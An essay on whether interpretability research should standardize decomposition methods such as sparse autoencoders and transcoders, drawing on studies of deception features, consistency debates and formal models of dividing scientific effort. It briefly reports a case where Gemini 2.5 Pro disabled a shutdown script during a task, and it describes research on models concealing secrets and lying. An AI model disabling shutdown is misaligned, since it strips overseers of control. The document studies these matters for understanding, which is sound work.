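# Should interpretability research standardize on one way of decomposing neural networks, or keep several?

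## What could be standardized, and what the competing methods are

Mechanistic interpretability studies the numbers inside a neural network, as well as its behavior, to try to explain how the network turns its input into its output. A training process sets those numbers, so a language model contains billions of values with no documentation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and then test it. The first step is called decomposition. Researchers have several methods for it, which yield different parts, and the field has not settled on one.

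Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, studied Qwen3-4B, an openly available language model. They gave it 100 prompts in which a system message supplies a secret word and says that it needs to stay hidden, and the user then asks for the word. They used a tool called a transcoder to trace which internal parts led from words like "hidden" to the model's answer, and collected by hand 112 parts that they named deception features. When they turned down the ten most frequent features, the model revealed the word in every case where it had concealed it. Turning the same ten up made it conceal the word in 21% of the cases where it had previously revealed it.

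Now suppose a second group studies deception in the same model, Qwen3-4B, with a different tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It can use existing SAEs, since *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a suite that covers this model. Suppose the group reports 80 deception features of its own. Have the two groups found the same thing?

The two groups can't match parts by number, because part 4,000 in one list has no relation to part 4,000 in the other. According to *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), even matching parts between two SAEs requires first choosing what to compare: the directions of the parts, the inputs on which they are active, their effects on the output, or the explanations people attach to them. These comparisons can give different answers, and a single entry in one list may be spread over several in the other.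 The definitions may also differ. Lim and colleagues concede that there is no standard definition of a deception feature, and their own definition of deception (withholding information because the user said to) is arguably closer to keeping a secret than to lying. So a mismatch between the two lists could come from the tools, the definitions, the labels or a mistake, and the groups have no agreed way to find out which.

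### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called activations. Inside a layer, an attention sublayer moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer transforms each token's activations separately. Both sublayers add their output to a running total called the residual stream.

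Early researchers studied the MLP's neurons, which are its individual units and the obvious parts to study. However, many neurons respond to unrelated kinds of input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, or weighted mix of neurons. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that this remains a hypothesis for large language models.

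Bricken and colleagues give a reason for mixed neurons that doesn't involve superposition. A network might have a single on-off neuron and be trained on text with four equally common, mutually exclusive patterns, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires for only one pattern, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favors the neuron that is harder to interpret. It is an open question whether a network contains one true list of features that the right tool could find, and Bricken and colleagues say they are agnostic about it.

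What they proposed in place of neurons was the SAE, a small neural network trained on the activations of the large one. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, it has an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector of $n$ numbers. The encoder turns it into a much longer list $f(x)$, in which no entry is negative and nearly all are zero; the function $\sigma$ does the zeroing. The decoder then adds up the columns of $W_{dec}$, each weighted by its entry in $f(x)$, to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original. Those columns are the dictionary. McDougall and colleagues call one learned direction a latent, which keeps it apart from the features that the network itself is supposed to use. (The 112 "deception features" of Lim and colleagues are latents in this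 sense.)

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following quantity small, on average, over a very large number of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

The left term is the reconstruction error. The right term is the number of active latents multiplied by a penalty $\lambda$. That number, averaged over tokens, is called L0 and is the usual measure of sparsity. A raw count provides almost no gradient for training, so Bricken and colleagues instead penalized the summed size of the entries (an L1 penalty). Later variants keep only the $k$ largest entries, or learn a cut-off for each latent.

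In a toy example, changing the penalty $\lambda$ on each active latent changes which description is best. Let the activation be $x = (3.2, 3.9)$, let the biases be zero, and let the dictionary hold three directions: $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Using the two axis directions at strengths 3.2 and 3.9 reproduces $x$ exactly, so the loss is just the penalty, $2\lambda$. Using only $(0.6, 0.8)$ at strength 5 gives $(3, 4)$, which has a squared error of $0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.05$ and a total loss of $0.05 + \lambda$. The single latent has the lower loss when $\lambda = 0.1$ (0.15 against 0.20), but the pair does when $\lambda = 0.01$ (0.02 against 0.06).

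A number the researcher picks, rather than anything in the activation, determines which description is the right one. A real encoder computes one answer in a single pass instead of comparing alternatives for each input, but the same number affects what it learns. The size of the dictionary and the random starting point of training also affect what it learns.

### Other ways to take a network apart

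A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE but a different target. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image generator, trained both tools on the same MLP sublayers with one difference: the SAE reconstructs the sublayer's output from that output, while the transcoder predicts the output from the sublayer's input. The transcoder therefore imitates a step of computation, whereas the SAE describes a state. This makes transcoders useful for tracing. McDougall and colleagues point out that the direct connections between transcoder latents are linear when attention patterns are held fixed, so a researcher can calculate how much one latent contributes to another. Lim and colleagues built their account of deception on such traces. The difference between the tools is also a reason to expect the two groups' lists to differ even if neither group made a mistake, since an SAE latent might activate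 when a prompt mentions secrecy whether or not the next sublayer uses that information.

A crosscoder is one sparse dictionary trained on the activations of several layers at once, or of several models. It has a single list of latent strengths and a separate decoder for each layer, so a feature that persists through ten layers can appear once instead of ten times. Researchers also use crosscoders to compare two models.

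Cross-layer transcoders combine the two ideas. Each latent takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the traced paths but requires many decoders. Barez and colleagues count $L(L+1)/2$ for a model with $L$ layers, or 465 for a 30-layer model. They cite roughly 3,800 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train a full set for a model with nine billion parameters.

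Weight-based methods, also called parameter decomposition, leave the activations alone and split up the weights, the learned numbers that stay fixed while text passes through. The reasoning, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) recounts it, is that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, then the weights are a natural place to look for them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) started this line with components that were each as large as the entire network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) cut the memory cost by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces:

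$$W \approx \sum_c \vec{U}_c \vec{V}_c^{\top}$$

Each piece responds to one direction in its input, $\vec{V}_c$, and writes one direction to its output, $\vec{U}_c$. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They train for four properties: the pieces should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should matter on any given input, each should be simple, and removing any combination of those that don't matter should leave the output intact. To enforce the last property, they search for the combinations of removals that damage the output most and train against them.

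A third group that studied deception this way would report pieces of weight matrices. Matching those to SAE latents or transcoder latents would require another convention.

### Five things a field can standardize

"Standardizing" can mean agreements that bind researchers to very different degrees, listed here from least to most binding.

1. File formats and software. The author of *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) examined a Gemma 3 model from Google by running its activations through a published SAE with SAELens, a shared software library. The paper gives the library's version number and the exact file, so anyone can repeat the step: 2,560 numbers in, 16,384 latents out. A common format commits nobody to a view about which decomposition is best. Shared software can still tilt a field towards the methods it supports. Lim and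 colleagues mention the shortage of libraries for training transcoders as a reason why they relied on ones that others had trained.

2. Tests and reporting rules. SAEBench is a shared set of tests for SAEs, and Barez and colleagues ask researchers to publish, next to the reconstruction error, the share of latents that never activate, the rate of duplicates, and the stability of the latents across training runs. Everyone stays free to use any method, provided that the tests suit it. That proviso can fail. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) notes that one common test, sparse probing, measures how well the latents preserve the information in the original activations. An SAE's training aims at exactly that, whereas a transcoder's latents should relate more to what the network needs for processing the input.

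3. Reference artifacts, meaning published dictionaries that many groups use in place of training their own. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, took their SAE for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model from the public Gemma Scope collection when they tested whether SAE latents help to detect lies. Two groups that load the same file can at least be sure that a given latent number means the same direction to both. They also share whatever is wrong with the file. An artifact need not favor one method: Gemma Scope 2 contains SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders, plus cross-layer transcoders for its two smallest models.

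4. A feature vocabulary, a shared set of names for latents that lets groups refer to the same thing. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, depended on names of this kind, which an automatic procedure had attached to Gemma Scope latents. They put models into a hidden-role game in which lying pays. Latents labeled "deception and betrayal" or "deception and manipulation" mostly stayed inactive during the lies, and the only one that came on reliably had a label about secrecy. The two most influential latents in the study by Lim and colleagues, found in another model with another tool, also had labels about secrecy and obscuring information. Perhaps that is a real agreement, and perhaps two sets of labels happen to use the same word. (DeLeeuw and colleagues call their own findings preliminary.) A working vocabulary would have to settle such cases, and it would have to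 say what counts as deception in the first place. Moustafa and colleagues, who separated fabrication, omission and exaggeration, found that the type of lie in a detector's training data substantially changed what it could detect.

5. The method itself. Everybody would use, say, transcoders, and a group that wanted to use something else would have to justify it. The nearest thing so far is habit: Barez and colleagues write that SAEs have become a standard tool for extracting features. Their own guidance is more mixed, with SAEs for the residual stream, transcoders for MLP outputs, and crosscoders or cross-layer transcoders for anything that spans layers. Agreement at this level binds most because software, training courses and earlier results all come to depend on the choice, and a field that changes its mind has to redo them.

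A field can adopt some of these agreements without the others. A researcher can want common file formats and tests but oppose a common method, since shared formats and tests make it easier to run several methods on one model and compare the results. A field could also agree that everyone trains SAEs while each group trains its own. Anyone arguing for or against standardizing therefore has to specify which of the five they mean and which their evidence applies to. For example, separate training runs of one SAE often yield different latents, which matters a good deal for a vocabulary built on a single dictionary but is irrelevant to a file format.

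## The arguments interpretability researchers have published

Most of the researchers who have argued about how to decompose networks were asking narrower questions than whether the whole field should standardize, such as whether one tool gives the same answer twice, or whether a network has one correct set of parts. Their answers bear on standardization, though often only by implication, and it takes some care to tell which of the five levels each answer applies to.

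### Should two training runs give the same dictionary?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that consistency should be one of the main criteria for judging SAEs. By consistency they mean that independent training runs, with the same data and the same architecture, converge on equivalent dictionaries. Two dictionaries are equivalent in their strict sense if every direction in one matches a direction in the other after reordering and rescaling. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

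1. A finding about latents is worth building on only if other groups can replicate it and reuse its labels. If the training data are private, outsiders also need some reason to believe that the latents aren't accidents of one run.
2. A dictionary that changes with the seed undermines all of this. A circuit from one run may have no counterpart in the next, and somebody has to label the latents again.
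3. High consistency is attainable with the right architecture.
4. So researchers should measure consistency, report it routinely and work on improving it.

The third premise needs the most support. A dictionary holds more directions than an activation holds numbers, so many different combinations can add up to the same activation, and there seems to be no reason why two runs should agree. Song and colleagues answer with a theorem from the older mathematics of sparse coding. Take a dictionary $A$ in which no two different combinations of at most $k$ directions produce the same activation:

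$$A f = A f' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f' \quad \text{whenever } \|f\|_0 \le k \text{ and } \|f'\|_0 \le k$$

Then, if the set of examples is rich enough, any other dictionary with the same property that reproduces those examples exactly, using at most $k$ directions for each, must be the same dictionary up to order and scale. TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest entries, satisfy the sparsity condition by construction, and Song and colleagues argue that training pushes them towards the remaining conditions.

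"Rich enough" is a demanding condition. The paper's version of the theorem requires $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ examples for a dictionary of $d$ latents, of which $k$ are active at a time. For the smallest synthetic test, with 16 latents and three active at a time, the formula gives 940,800 examples, although the test went well with 50,000. For the 16,384 latents trained on a real language model, it gives more than $10^{24}$ even if only three could be active at once, and the training data had 500 million tokens. The theorem also assumes no reconstruction error, whereas real SAEs leave some. So the theorem shows how consistency is possible, but the evidence that real models allow it comes from measurements, in which the paper's best SAEs scored about 0.80 out of 1.

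Song and colleagues address several objections. Some researchers regard latents as merely a convenient way to divide up activations, which gives no reason to expect perfect agreement across runs. Song and colleagues reply that a convenient decomposition is more useful if its parts stay the same from run to run. Others worry that demanding stability too early would stifle exploration. Song and colleagues accept a single run for exploration, but want more than that to support a claim about causes or safety.

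A harder objection to answer is that a procedure can be consistent and wrong. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, returns the same directions every time it runs on the same data (barring ties), but researchers don't take this as evidence that the network uses those directions. The objection doesn't refute Song and colleagues' weaker claim that consistency is a prerequisite for canonical features, but it does mean that a low consistency score is much stronger evidence against a dictionary than a high score is for it.

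The paper recommends a reporting rule and shared benchmarks, the second of the five levels. It doesn't recommend SAEs over transcoders or weight-based methods, and agreement between two runs of one method doesn't show that different methods agree. The paper leans towards some kinds of SAE, because TopK and a close variant score best on its measure.

Researchers could also share a reference dictionary without adopting the criterion. Groups could then reuse its labels even though training is unstable, but they wouldn't learn whether its latents were accidents of one run, which was the point of the argument about private data.

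### Is there a right dictionary to agree on?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, doubt that SAEs have a canonical set of units to converge on. A canonical set is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). One hope for SAEs was that a large enough dictionary would supply such a set. They argue that no size does, because small dictionaries aren't complete and large ones aren't atomic. Adding certain latents from a larger dictionary improves a small one's reconstruction, and many latents in large dictionaries break down into combinations of simpler ones. For instance, a latent for Einstein decomposes into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

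The sparsity penalty explains why a larger dictionary can be worse in this respect. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each color and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary with nine can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The nine latents contain no information that the six lack, but training favors them because fewer are active at a time.

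This example also shows that Leask and colleagues and Song and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Suppose every run with six latents finds the same six, and every run with nine finds the same nine. Consistency is then perfect at both sizes, but a group using the small dictionary and a group using the large one still share no entries.

Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should either look for canonical units with other methods or try SAEs of several sizes and keep whichever suits the task. They don't say what the field as a whole should adopt, but their conclusion suggests fairly directly that a single reference dictionary would impose one level of detail on everyone who used it. Publishing dictionaries of several sizes would avoid this. A feature vocabulary has the same problem, since its compilers would have to decide whether "blue square" is one entry or a phrase made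 of two.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim about atomicity. A direction for Einstein may lie close to a sum of other directions even if the network doesn't build it from them. The same technique splits a latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities, which look more like associations than parts. Leask and colleagues note that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they say they don't know whether canonical units exist.

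Even if there are no canonical units, researchers could still adopt a standard, because a convention has to be shared but doesn't have to be true. If no one dictionary is uniquely correct for a network, that may even be a reason to pick one by agreement, as long as people remember that they picked it. Leask and colleagues don't address this because they were arguing against a belief about SAEs, not against a convention.

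### Different parts for different purposes

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, go further and question whether researchers should look for a single correct decomposition. They point out that researchers often write as if there were one, as when Sharkey and colleagues speak of carving networks at their joints. Other sciences give little support to this idea. A neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a simple step in a larger mechanism, or explain the firing itself by describing how ion channels open and close. Neither description is more real than the other, and which one matters depends on what the scientist wants to know.

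If networks are like this, then researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. The best parts for controlling a model's output may not be the best parts for detecting deception. Philosophers call the general view explanatory pluralism. Feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one as the dictionary grows, is an anomaly for someone who expects one true list of features, but a pluralist can accept that the larger dictionary may just describe the same network in finer detail.

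The biological comparison has a limit. An account of ion channels helps explain why a neuron fires, so descriptions at those two levels are compatible. Two SAE dictionaries trained on the same layer from different seeds describe the network at the same scale. If one contains a latent for concealing a secret and the other contains nothing like it, they conflict, and pluralism about levels doesn't justify leaving that conflict unresolved. Williams and colleagues partly address this problem. Under the pluralism they describe, scientists should integrate their models, and they hope that explicit assumptions will help separate real obstacles from artifacts of a scheme, though they don't provide a procedure for doing this.

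Williams and colleagues take no position on field-wide standards. By implication, their argument counts against a single method and against any vocabulary that presumes one true list of features. They acknowledge that some interpretability researchers are already pluralists. They do want more uniform terminology, because researchers use "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation.

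The distinction is useful for the two groups who compared their lists of deception features. They could agree that the model represents secrecy, which is a claim about content, while disagreeing about which directions represent it. A shared vocabulary for content would therefore be compatible with several decompositions, but it would need finer labels than "deception". Williams and colleagues imagine one circuit that hides dangerous capabilities from regulators, another that withholds the home addresses of public figures, and a third that withholds a diagnosis and sends a person with chest pain to emergency care. The label "deception" would cover all three, although a developer would want to remove only the first.

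### Choosing methods by their results

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed a way to test whether a decomposition serves its purpose, as part of an approach it called pragmatic interpretability. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and had tracked its progress by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say what a better score was useful for. It concluded that a project needs a proxy task, which is a measurable task on which success would be evidence of progress towards a larger goal, such as catching a model that schemes. It recommended that researchers then try any method that might work, starting with those that are simplest and need the fewest resources, and build something complicated only if those fail.

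In one of the team's own examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from Google, was working through math problems in an environment that would shut it down partway, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model complied every time, so they didn't need to decompose the network.

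On this view, each project should decide whether to use SAEs, transcoders or neither. The team moved toward this position because its results with SAEs on practical tasks were disappointing. It didn't argue against standardization as such, but it wanted complete reverse engineering to be one bet among many instead of the dominant approach, which is hard to reconcile with a compulsory method. It didn't call for a shared test suite either, because each project picks its own proxy. Its proposal is closer to standardizing the habit of checking a method against simple alternatives on a task somebody cares about.

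Critics replied in 2026 that the performance measure displaces understanding. Interpretability research has to do the extra work of examining a model's internals, and then compete with methods such as prompting that skip that work. If research is judged only by its score, only work that beats the baseline survives, and learning how the model does something stops counting as a result in its own right. The critics' example was a tool in which one language model describes another's activations in ordinary English. Such descriptions may well help an auditor, but the describing model can infer things that the activation doesn't contain, and nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which part of the description.

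The DeepMind team had anticipated some of this, arguing that proxy tasks can test understanding directly. Researchers can train a hidden goal into a model and see whether colleagues can discover it, or they can predict what an intervention will do and then check. This seems right, but the reply is stronger for predictions about interventions, which are harder to get right without knowing something about the mechanism. Colleagues can pass a hidden-goal test by any route, and the team itself noted that in one such exercise some successful solutions amounted to a clever search through the training data.

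The two sides also disagree less than the dispute suggests. The team warned that proxies fail when researchers optimize them too hard, and it agreed that some fraction of the field should follow its curiosity without a task in mind. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the size of that fraction. More important for standardization, tests can work for or against it. A score that everyone watches can lead a field to settle on one method without anyone having decided on it. It can also bring attention to an unfashionable method that would otherwise have to wait for an influential laboratory to take it up.

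### Common rules of evidence without a common method

Several papers from 2026 seek agreement on what evidence a claim needs, whichever tool produced it. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) start from a case in which two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory accounts of the mechanism behind the same behavior. A third paper later showed that both were partly right but could not be compared because their experimental methods differed. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues conclude that the field needs common guidelines for auditing experiments and a public platform where people can post replications, failures and criticisms.

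They say each approach should have its own guidelines, which should set minimal requirements and stay open to revision to avoid "locking in assumptions too early". For sparse dictionaries, their example is checking that a latent fires on all the cases it supposedly covers, since a narrower latent sometimes fires in its place on some of them. Their opening case arguably supports keeping several methods as well as setting guidelines. If both teams had used the same method in the same way, they might have agreed on half of the truth, and nobody would have had a reason to look for the rest.

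In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that researchers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. If a researcher increases an SAE latent's activation and the model's answer changes, the intervention had an effect. But to conclude that this latent is the mechanism, the researcher has to assume, among other things, that the dictionary recovered the network's own directions and not a different set that overlaps with them. Economists call these identification assumptions because they are the conditions under which the data single out one cause. Lin and Liu want every paper to state whether its claim is causal, name its strategy for identifying the cause, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if they failed. The assumptions differ by method, and the proposal doesn't require any particular theory of causation.

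Lin and Liu's evidence that papers neglect these assumptions is weaker than it looks. They examined ten papers they had selected by hand and found no section devoted to the assumptions. Two people then coded 30 papers and again found none, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal such a section. Lin and Liu say their position doesn't depend on the counts, which is fair because the logical point stands without them. They also overstate Leask and colleagues' findings when they infer that, without canonical units, an SAE's decomposition is arbitrary up to rotation. Leask and colleagues found that the latents of larger and smaller dictionaries are related in systematic ways, and an arbitrary rotation would generally destroy the sparsity that SAEs are trained for.

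*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) offers a single scale for claims from any method, based on the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The ladder's three rungs are what goes together with what, what happens after an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. A claim overreaches when it is on a higher rung than the method behind it. A pilot study applied the scale to 186 claims from 50 papers on topics including circuits, SAEs and steering. Language models classified the claims, and the selection of papers wasn't formally stratified, so the pilot is better evidence that the scale works across methods than of how often researchers overclaim.

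Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct case that researchers can use different methods while sharing the same reasoning, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They regard neurons, sparse features, circuits and larger patterns of activity as compatible descriptions at different scales. In their view, a researcher who picks one is making a hypothesis about where the explanation lies, and should test it against the neighboring levels. They want the field to share a sequence of questions: whether the network uses the information or merely contains it, what a part does if it matters, how the parts depend on each other, and what stays the same across training runs or models.

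Their example from neuroscience shows why claims about what a part does need separate evidence. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its singing at once, but if researchers destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers its song. The sudden disruption came partly from the effect on other circuits, so it didn't show that the region itself produces the song. Similarly, when Lim and colleagues turned down the ten latents to make a model reveal its secret, they showed that those latents matter for concealment, but not what each one contributes.

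All of these proposals concern tests and reporting rules, and their main attraction is that they seem neutral between methods, though it isn't clear that they are. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, require interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. By reproducible they mean, in part, that a method should identify the same mechanisms across runs, which is close to what Song and colleagues ask of SAEs. Barez and colleagues include stability among the five dimensions they would use to evaluate every method. A method whose individual latents vary with the seed will do badly under either standard, even if the larger structures it reveals are stable. Hu and colleagues avoid some of this problem by leaving open the level at which stability should appear. Anyone who writes common rules will have to choose a level, and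 that choice will favor some decompositions over others.

Common rules of evidence also do not solve the matching problem. Two groups that followed all of them would still need a shared dictionary, or a reliable way to translate between dictionaries, before they could compare their lists.

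## Formal models of how a research community should divide its effort

Shared rules of evidence don't determine how many people should work on each method. Philosophers and economists have built small mathematical models of this kind of choice. They had chemists, doctors and typists in mind, so a model's recommendation applies to interpretability only to the extent that its assumptions hold there.

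### Dividing people between two methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. X-ray crystallography gives any one chemist a better chance of finding it than guesswork and model-building, so they all use crystallography. Each chemist's choice is reasonable, but the community still hasn't found the structure, because in this case only model-building could reveal it and no one is using that method.

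To work out what the community should have done, Kitcher gives each method a return function, which is the chance that it delivers the answer when $n$ people work on it. The simplest one he considers is

$$p_i(n) = p_i\,(1 - e^{-kn})$$

where $p_i$ is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort and $k$ measures how quickly extra people help.

Here is an invented example with 20 interpretability researchers and two rival methods, A and B, only one of which can be right. If $n$ people work on A, it succeeds with probability $0.6(1 - 0.8^n)$, and for B the probability is $0.4(1 - 0.8^n)$. With everyone on A, the chance of success is about 0.59. This is almost the most that A can ever offer, so the last few people contribute very little. The twentieth person on A adds less than 0.2 percentage points, whereas the first person on B would add 8. The best arrangement puts 11 people on A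 and 9 on B, which raises the chance of success to about 0.89. Kitcher's formula for the best number on A gives nearly the same answer:

$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k} \approx 10.9$$

With $N = 20$ and $k = -\ln 0.8$, A's better prospects barely move the split from half and half. They would have to be about 70 times as good as B's before it made sense to put nobody on B.

The example slightly overstates the benefit of diversity, because the two prospects add up to 1, so one method is certain to be workable. If each method instead had its own independent chance of working, the best split would be 12 and 8, and the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 0.71, still well above 0.59. Kitcher likewise says that ruling out a double success only simplifies the algebra.

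### Setup costs can reverse the answer

A more serious problem is that the model assumes the first person on B produces results immediately. In practice, somebody has to write the training code, train the dictionaries and label the latents before anyone can use them to study deception. Suppose this work takes up the first 8 people on each method, so $n$ people contribute only as much as $n - 8$ did before. Putting everyone on A now gives about a 0.56 chance of success. The best split that gets both methods running is still 11 and 9, which leaves three people doing research with A and one with B. Its chance of success is only about 0.37.

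| People each method needs for its tools | Everyone on A | Best split with both methods running |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.37 |

The answer changes between 6 and 7 people, or about a third of the community. Kitcher makes a similar point with a different return function, under which a method progresses slowly until it has a critical mass of people, then quickly, then slowly again as it becomes saturated. A community large enough to saturate both methods should divide its effort between them, while one too small to saturate either should concentrate on the method with better prospects. For sizes in between, the answer depends on how close those prospects are.

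Anyone who uses this model to argue that interpretability needs several methods has to address how much effort it takes to set up a method. If good tools for both methods are publicly available, that effort falls towards zero and the top row of the table applies again.

If tools are released only for A, putting everyone on A gives 0.59, while the best split, 7 people on A and 13 on B (8 of the 13 building tools), gives about 0.74. Publishing tools for A, the leading method, therefore strengthens the case for having people work on B, because A no longer needs as many.

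Those people might not choose to go, however. Kitcher considers a community of egoists who care only about winning a prize, where everybody on the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. Egoists do surprisingly well because each researcher's chance of the prize falls as more people join the same method. If neither method needs setup work, the 20 researchers would settle at 13 on A and 7 on B, for a success rate of about 0.88. This stops working when only A's tools are public. With everyone on A, each researcher has roughly a 3% chance at the prize, while anyone in a group that moved to B would have at most about 2.1%, whatever the group's size. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can sometimes solve such problems by moving many people at once. That wouldn't be enough here, because everyone who moved would have a lower chance at the prize. Somebody would have to pay for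 B's tools for reasons other than credit.

### Recognizing success

Kitcher also assumes that everyone can tell whether an answer is correct. Chemists can often check a proposed structure, but interpretability researchers have no comparable way to check whether a decomposition is correct. Suppose the groups on A and B both always announce an answer, and the community has to choose between them by coin toss. Then the split of 11 and 9 gives about a 0.45 chance of choosing the correct answer, which is worse than putting everyone on A and accepting whatever they find. The split is better only if the community picks the correct answer at least two times in three when somebody has found it.

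This seems to me the most important mismatch.

A second method protects a field against the failure of its first only if researchers can tell when to switch, so it offers little protection when tests are poor. Better tests would raise the value of keeping several methods, so standardizing tests and keeping a variety of methods support each other.

Kitcher's treatment of rival theories deals with recognition more directly. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the favored theory is true and $q_2 = 1 - q_1$ the probability that its rival is. If everyone pursues the favorite, the community gains $u_1$ if it is true and loses $u_1$ if it is false. If the community divides, it gains a smaller amount $u_2$, but only if the true theory overcomes its current problems while the false one gets a fair trial and fails to. If a true theory has a chance $p$ of overcoming its problems, dividing is better when

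$$p\,u_2 > (q_1 - q_2)\,u_1$$

With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 and $p = 0.5$, dividing the community's effort is better as long as $u_2$ is more than a fifth of $u_1$. This result depends on an assumption Kitcher calls very optimistic, that a theory which overcomes all its problems is correct. Interpretability researchers have little reason to share that optimism, because a dictionary can be consistent and still wrong.

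Decomposition methods may also be complementary. A full account of how a model conceals information might need both SAEs and transcoders, for example. The field would then have reason to divide people between them even if everyone were certain that both methods work. The time and resources needed to set up each method would still limit how many a small field could support.

Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticized Kitcher's model and others like it. Weisberg's framework in *Division of Cognitive Labor* replaces the fixed set of methods with a landscape, where each point is a research approach whose value scientists discover only by exploring. This is closer to interpretability, where researchers keep combining old methods into new ones, such as cross-layer transcoders, that no earlier division of effort could have included.

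### Sharing results too quickly

In Kitcher's model, each method's prospects stay fixed. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, studies researchers who change their minds as evidence comes in, and asks whether each should see all the others' results.

He begins with four medical researchers, who can use an old treatment with a known success rate or a new one that may be better or worse. Their probabilities that the new one is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment they favor, so only the last two test the new one. Suppose the new treatment is better, but both get a mildly discouraging result, which has probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. The chance that both get such a result is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. After all four share their results, their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody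 favors the new treatment any longer, so they all use the old one. They learn nothing more about the new treatment that way, so they never correct their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have fallen only to about 0.56, and she would have tested the new treatment again.

Zollman then simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. In a cycle, each researcher sees the results of two neighbors. A wheel adds one researcher who is connected to everyone, and in a complete network everyone sees everyone's results. Groups in a cycle found the better option most often and groups in a complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster. He also tried every possible network of up to six people and found the same trade-off between reliability and speed. Well-connected groups are less reliable because everyone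 sees the same unlucky results at once. When only one person in a six-person group was still testing the better option, a complete network was almost three times as likely as the most reliable network to have nobody testing it in the next round.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings. In the original simulations, the better option succeeded 50.1% of the time and the worse one 50%, a difference that is very small to detect. With groups of ten and 1,000 trials per person in each round, raising the better option's rate to 51% reduced the cycle's advantage to less than two percentage points, and at 52.5% it disappeared. Larger groups also reduced it. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average,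 while the cycle reached it in every run but took 1,977 rounds. The cycle's advantage grew when researchers collected less data per round.

Restricting communication helps only when learning is hard, which happens when the options are close in quality, the community is small or data are scarce. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it is odd to want less information in these circumstances. They suggest it would be better for some researchers to keep investigating the less popular option, or for the community to demand more data before it drops one.

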